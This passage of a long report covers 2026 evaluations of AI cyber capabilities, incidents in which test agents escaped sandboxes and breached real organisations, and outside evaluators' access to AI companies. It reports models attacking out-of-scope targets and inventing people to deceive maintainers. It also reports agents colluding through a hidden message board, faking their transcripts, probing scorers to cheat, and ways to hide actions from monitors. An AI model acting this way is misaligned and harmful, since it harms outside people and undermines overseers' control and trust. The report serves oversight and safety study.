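AISI had misconfigured a router, which made the task easier by letting the agents reach internal servers from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside a company's internal network, but much weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version. Mathur adds in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI disabled internet access, unlike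 in a July 2026 evaluation in which it found agents acting against real people and organisations.

Zero Energy also had no security staff to notice an attack and respond. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now probably need human defenders. Such tests are much more complex and expensive, and a model's score would depend partly on the defenders' skill.

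### GPT-6 Astra outside its permitted targets

In a cyber range, AISI tells the model to attack and measures how far it gets. In September 2026 it published a different test, of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task. The test ran in a simulation with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers.

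The percentages would fit 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol, in 48 runs each. If so, the Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. But completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the more capable of two models would complete more attacks even if both attempted the same number.

The rate also depends on the situation AISI created. Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. It often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. A human supervisor who refused might have prevented some of the attacks. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to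 the listed, local targets. AISI thinks the main weakness of the test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in these tests Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results could be right, because a model that usually respects limits may still break them in a particular situation. According to Socket, OpenAI's system card describes the independent findings, but its launch announcement left them out.

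### The tested version and the public version

The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI describes several layers of protection, including training the model to refuse, classifiers that check its use, and later detection of abuse. A customer who gave this version a task like Zero Energy would probably get a refusal and learn almost nothing about the model's hacking ability. AISI's results don't show what a customer could get Astra to do.

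| Set-up | What testers can learn | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers off, with instructions to attack | How capable the model is if its safeguards fail | Whether a customer could get the same help |
| Classifiers off, with limits on permitted targets | Whether the model respects limits when no filter blocks it | How often it would break them in ordinary work |
| Some safeguards on, with scores visible and bans off | Which part of the protection fails, and how | How hard an ordinary attacker would find it |
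| Public version with every safeguard on | What a customer can get from the product | What the model could do without the safeguards |

The tests with classifiers off matter even to people who only use the public version, because an attacker might find a new jailbreak or steal the weights. Similar abilities may also appear in open-weight models, which people can run without a developer's filters. Haigh expects that to happen during 2027, according to Diario TI.

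These tests don't measure how well the public safeguards work. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block the behaviour it saw in September. To find out how often they succeed, a tester would have to repeat the runs with the classifiers on and compare the rates.

### What outside readers miss

The detailed accounts of the 2025 work came from the companies whose safeguards the institutes had tested. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received "non-public tooling and safeguard details" and refers readers to the companies' posts for more detail. Those posts mostly describe flaws that the companies had fixed or were using to improve their safeguards. Readers cannot tell how serious the other flaws were, or whether some remained unfixed.

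Some of this secrecy is justified, because it keeps working jailbreaks away from people who would misuse them and keeps test questions out of training data. But it also hides differences between companies. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, reports that AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and that the quality of protection varied by company. Its headline findings don't name the companies, so a customer can't use them to choose a safer product.

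OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* proposes that evaluators disclose the system they tested, its tools, their methods and resources, and how they checked the results. AISI's account of Zero Energy covers much of this, including the router mistake. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, so the first customers had it about two weeks before the public could read the findings. The Prime Minister saw them earlier, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

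Outside researchers can build their own ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of them, with automatic scoring and the same prompts and step limits for every system. The agents in its tests often missed hidden ways into a network, set off traps and performed unevenly when they repeated a task. Other researchers can rerun these tests and check the scores, but they can't check AISI's results for Astra unless OpenAI also gives them a version without the cyber safeguards.

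## The 2026 incidents in which tests reached real systems

In AISI's September test, GPT-6 Astra attacked imitation targets. In other cyber tests in 2026, agents attacked real companies and people, and the causes differed. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment. Anthropic and Google tested models in environments they believed were closed but which had a live internet connection. AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and did not anticipate what they would do with it. A stronger barrier might have stopped OpenAI's agents, and checking the connection would have protected Anthropic and Google, but neither would have helped AISI.

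### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had given them no internet access and meant them to work separately, but they could install software through a shared package server that had internet access. The agents exploited flaws in this server to get online and also used it to leave messages for each other.

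OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production systems, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had identified the source. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement by then, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

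OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. The agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled the crash did not know how significant the message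 board was.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, and kept looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

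### Closed environments with an open connection

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. All six involved the test environment of Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cyber tests. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

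In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

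The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It was the newest of the three, but Anthropic warns against reading much into that because the models faced different situations.

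Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't show that breaches are rare when an agent has a live connection, because Anthropic didn't separately report how many runs had the faulty set-up. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. It had happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic found it only after examining sessions that the first review had left out.

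Google's Gemini also reached real systems, belonging to three organisations, in tests that Irregular ran in May. In one case, a fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases and that the organisations had been notified. Journalists made the incidents public in September. Google had reportedly not disclosed them at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Raftari found no public technical report on the case, so outsiders can't check Google's account or tell whether Gemini and Claude met the same faulty scenario.

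### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

AISI was using seven models to compare two cyber ranges. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people.

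In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

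The two actions by Sol came from a single run, so the problem affected nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 with Sol (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, which makes the difference between the two models' rates less certain than it appears.

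Some agents also had faulty instructions, which made them believe they could not solve the task within the permitted scope. This can't be the whole explanation, because other agents went outside that scope even though they had what they needed.

Testers took very different amounts of time to notice that something had gone wrong:

| Test | First known access to, or action against, real outside systems | When the tester knew |
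|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in July | 9 July | 19 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 23–24 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | By 9 September |
| Google | May | By late July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July |

AISI and OpenAI learned of their incidents from general security monitoring that neither had designed to watch the tests. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them.

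### What six days at OpenAI could establish

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. The investigators could ask for data and talk to researchers, but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.

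At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps to show how an attack worked, but not how many agents declined to join in. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, which it had found by searching simply for agents that had used the message board. It also supplied the board itself, which held more than 70,000 messages and files.

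METR used the board's messages to check the transcripts for gaps. It took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that agents in its dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, but it would have been hard to remove an important agent from the transcripts without leaving messages with no matching transcript.

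The investigation gives good evidence of the attack's scale. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, though some only briefly. The rate among all agents in the tests was much lower, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands and most never used the board. The transcripts contained the raw chain of thought, which shows that agents acknowledged the attack was outside their task before joining anyway.

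Access to the agents' reasoning also helped explain why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. The accounts overlap, because OpenAI also describes agents reasoning at length about the scorer. But METR's account suggests that hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

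### What the investigators could not test

The investigators could not run the research model that drove the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from testing causes in the most direct way, by changing one thing and running the model again. METR could read an agent's reasons for joining the attack but could not find out whether the agent would have refused if the instructions had forbidden contact with outside systems, or if it had been allowed to give up.

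The volume of text was another obstacle. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 65,000 hours. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

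The agents made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an attacking agent's deception without making clear that it was malicious. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR was using the model to investigate other copies of itself. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

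The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents had experimented with faking the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Such errors should not much affect large counts, such as how many agents used the board. Individual anecdotes and claims about what the agents did not do are less certain.

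Some of the most important questions were outside the agreed scope. METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned fixes would work. It covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The public has to rely on OpenAI to explain why nobody stopped the tests sooner. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

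OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 and cut some details of how the research model was trained and used. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where METR says so. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

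Anthropic has discussed giving METR all the transcripts from its first three incidents and the ability to query the relevant models, which would allow the experiments that were impossible at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the chief executives of both companies have since promised to host outside evaluators.

### New conditions for outside testers

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says both internal and external tests have resumed. Some high-risk training environments remained paused until someone could review them by hand.

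Organisations that test Anthropic's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester first asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and fixes whatever it finds.
- Someone confirms that the task has a solution.
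- The prompt lists what is in and out of scope, and states limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, while "You do not have internet access" is not.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

The rule about wording is an easy improvement. If the model is told it has no internet access and someone makes a mistake with the network, the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies after such a mistake. The monitoring rule is harder to follow because ordinary API accounts don't show Claude's raw reasoning, so outside evaluators would need deeper access to monitor it fully. Following the rules also takes time, and evaluators with only a week or two before a launch have little to spare.

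Testers who need internet access must work out with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. This gives Anthropic more influence than before over how outsiders test its models. In this case there is a good reason for that influence, because a badly run test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

The measures OpenAI announced on 26 August are mainly about its own research systems. They include more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and much more monitoring of chains of thought. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable, and is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

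In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has added a test of whether a model stops when a badly configured hacking challenge has no permitted solution.

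### Realism against containment

A cyber test without internet access may underestimate a model, because real attackers can look things up, download tools and contact people. But an agent with internet access can affect people outside the test. Testers can partly avoid this dilemma by building imitations of the services an agent might use. If Mythos 5 had uploaded its package to a copy of the public registry, the testers would have seen the same attempt, and no outside computer would have run the package.

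Testers can add decoys, fake systems outside the permitted targets. An agent has no legitimate reason to touch a decoy, so contact with one is a clear sign that it has gone beyond those targets. The imitations still need a network with no route to the real internet. OpenAI's package server was a limited service with a harmless purpose, but it had its own internet connection, and the agents used it to leave the test environment.

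People are harder to imitate. AISI's most serious case depended on how a maintainer responded to pressure from invented colleagues. A language model can play such parts, and Anthropic has used one to simulate every response that an agent's tools would give. In those simulations, Anthropic tested a model it had deliberately trained on tasks that allowed cheating, and the model attacked simulated outside companies. Several publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is reassuring only if they mistook the simulation for reality, which is also uncertain for Astra in AISI's September test.

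More realistic test environments could also make accidents worse. Cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise, as Anthropic points out. If a mistake connects the range to the internet, a model that has seen many convincing fakes has more reason to treat a real company as another fake.

Raftari therefore argues that testers should not depend on the model's judgement. He proposes turning the written scope of a test into permissions that the network enforces. If the task is to attack one server, the network allows connections only to that server, regardless of the agent's judgement. Login details that an agent finds would not work without separate approval. His framework also includes monitoring across runs, which would matter for agents that leave each other messages. Raftari presents it as a research programme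 with hypotheses to test, so there is no evidence yet of how well the whole system would work.

Closing an environment can cause trouble if its tasks still depend on something outside it. The first known attempt to misuse OpenAI's package server came on 8 May, from an agent whose spreadsheet task linked to files it couldn't download. Checking that every task is solvable would help, but is difficult for benchmarks like ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way.

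Raftari suggests giving agents a permitted way to stop, such as reporting that they are blocked or asking for help. But an agent may then give up on a task it could have solved, and the tester would underestimate its abilities. That matters in a test of dangerous capabilities, though probably less than another attack on a company outside the test.

AISI's later work suggests that tests require open internet access less often than testers used to assume. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range without it. Solving a sealed range is strong evidence of ability because the agent had no outside help, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with tools or information from the internet.

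## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to ask OpenAI for each set of transcripts and had only six days on site. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for longer, with nearly the same access as employees to its internal systems, staff and documents. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host them. Outsiders working inside the two companies have already found things that no API test could have shown, but the companies still have a large say in whom these outsiders may question and how much evidence they may publish.

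### What employee-like access adds to an API

Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model tampers with the timer on a programming task, as o3 did in METR's tests. Through an API, the evaluator can repeat the task and measure how often this happens, but can't find out why the model learned to do it or whether it also does it in real work. Inside the company, the same evaluator could use other sources:

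- Training records contain the model's attempts at its training tasks and the score each one earned. If attempts with a doctored timer scored well, training probably taught the model to cheat.
- Unreleased checkpoints let the evaluator run the task on earlier versions of the model and see when the cheating began.
- Monitoring logs record what the model did for the company's own staff. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may misbehave there.
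- Staff can explain what the records leave out. An engineer may remember that a colleague replaced the scoring program in the week the cheating started.

Nobody can read all of these records, so what an evaluator finds depends on how they are allowed to search. Suppose the model made a million attempts in training and tampered with the timer in 100 of them. An evaluator who reads attempts at random would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. If the company's own monitor flagged 60 of the 100, an evaluator who reads the flagged attempts will find the problem within minutes. But an evaluator who receives only the flagged attempts will never see the other 40 and will learn mainly about failures the company could already detect.

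### The first exercises inside the companies

METR tried this kind of work before anyone made a public pledge. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* followed two months later and covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means,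 motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI had that right over METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies could remove non-public information about themselves, but METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, they removed nothing important to its conclusions. Any company could also leave the exercise without an announcement, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

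OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. Both flaws were in the software around the models, so someone querying a model through an API could not have found them. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

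### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise that day. OpenAI later linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

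Six days after the pledges, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation organisations. The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and do not make payment depend on the findings.
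2. Each company hosts several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact evidence only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety.
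4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' data can be an exception.

Some of the signatories have an interest in the matter because they work for organisations that want this access. Still, the conditions are specific enough to compare with what the companies later agreed to. The time limit on redaction may be the most demanding condition, because almost any technical detail could count as intellectual property, and without a limit a company could withhold it permanently.

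### What the companies agreed to

Six METR staff have worked at Anthropic using company equipment since October as part of the embedded programme. Between August and October, METR also separately studied how fast the company's research is advancing. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies and evaluates AI systems) and Goodfire (which develops tools for interpreting models' internals).

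Apollo has published the most detailed terms of the four. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of Apollo's announcement, and *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (Infobae, 2026) describes further limits. The table compares these terms with those of METR's study at Anthropic and the summer exercise at OpenAI.

| | METR's study at Anthropic | METR and Redwood's summer exercise at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
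|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How fast is progress, and how much of it is due to AI? | Can agents evade OpenAI's monitoring? | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? |
| Time | 12 August to 29 October | 21 July to 11 August | Four months |
| Material | Scores of unreleased models, training and computing data, surveys, internal documents; a few items withheld as too sensitive | Internal code and documents, on OpenAI devices that stayed on the premises | Code, training data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed models, periods and questions |
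| Staff | About 15 interviews, with particularly sensitive topics excluded | Some technical staff | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others |
| Redaction | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI could remove sensitive information; the public got only a broad summary | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
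| What evaluators may say about redactions | That they exist, and whether the findings depend on them | Nothing independently | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to check them |

Apollo will send a team of six to test four claims. The first is that training did not encourage models to undermine their developer, which Apollo can check against training data and records of changes to the training. The second is that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour. An outsider with an API could partly test this, especially with a helpful-only model. The third is that models have not tried this while working inside OpenAI, and settling that requires internal logs. For the fourth, Apollo will examine whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

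Limits on access also limit what evaluators can conclude. If Apollo sees the logs of two OpenAI models for June and July and finds no sign that either worked against the company, it has evidence about those models in those months, but it can't conclude that no OpenAI model has ever done so.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in May, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report that. If it has no access to those logs, it can ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is a sensible protection against publishing gossip, and the right to report a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to use the rule to suppress true information.

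METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In one, it will look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is scored on the results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will be able to sample checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records, which should let it look for failures that OpenAI's monitor missed. In the other, it will test the monitor, though the two sides had agreed on this assessment only provisionally in November.

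Transluce will examine whether the safety tests OpenAI runs after training are good enough, and in 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Few outside tests address how a company uses its results. A company can run an excellent test and then release the model despite the result, and an evaluator who sees only the model would not know this had happened.

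Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training and help find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the "primary audience" is its own researchers. This makes Goodfire's work closer to technical help than to an audit.

### METR's report on the pace of Anthropic's research

In a study of Anthropic published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

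The estimate starts from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's own range is wider because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at other work. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than METR's baseline, the speed-up would be about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

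METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's compute may have kept growing, but steady growth was already part of the old pace, so it can't explain the increase. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 without it. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

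Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. But even if the answers were accurate, they could fit a much smaller speed-up for the company. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

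1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 12, the overall speed-up is 2 when f is about 0.55. The company would move only twice as fast if 45% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish or agreeing on what to try next, took as long as before.

The study is good evidence that inside access can change what evaluators find. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, while METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, and the change in the pattern of progress is more interesting. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The unreleased models, including three whose training finished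 between July and October, make that explanation much less plausible.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it was not confident in that judgement, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information. This is a reason to give evaluators time as well as data, since a team that left after two weeks might have published one of the earlier conclusions.

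According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The public version relies mainly on the benchmark index and similar estimates, although METR's conclusions rest partly on evidence that readers can't see.

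Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He added that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence, and that the study was separate from Anthropic's embedded programme.

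The safety argument is reasonable for some of the evidence. If METR had described a training method that doubled efficiency, competitors would copy it. The argument seems harder to apply to a broad figure, such as the share of research time that AI saves. Outsiders can't judge how much of the redacted material was of each kind without reading it. Commercial and safety reasons also favour the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which led to a particular one.

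Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they should. They can compare the scores of Anthropic's public models with independent rankings, but they can't recalculate the estimate for its unreleased models, examine the basis for the 80% figure or look for bottlenecks that METR missed. METR acknowledges that the report is not transparent about its evidence, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret some of the data. This uncertainty makes outside checks more valuable, because another expert might read the same figures differently.

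Showing the full report to a second evaluator could reduce the problem, because the evaluator could say whether the evidence supports the conclusions without making the report public. Mowshowitz would go further and have the US Congress subpoena the report. OpenAI later released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed over time. This suggests that a company can publish at least one measure of its progress, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have published everything it removed.

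In a second report, published the same day, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers with only the public report could not have checked its description of the company's progress.

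METR had already done a similar review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It published two versions of that review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with the second. Such reviews need much less access than an embedded team does, and they can lead a company to correct what it tells the public.

The November findings may also matter for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands under the policy.

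The publication of this report does not prove that Anthropic would allow every finding to be published. A doubling in the pace of research alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may attract investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Publication of a report that its safeguards had failed would be stronger evidence that Anthropic allows unfavorable findings to appear.

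### Criticism of OpenAI's programme

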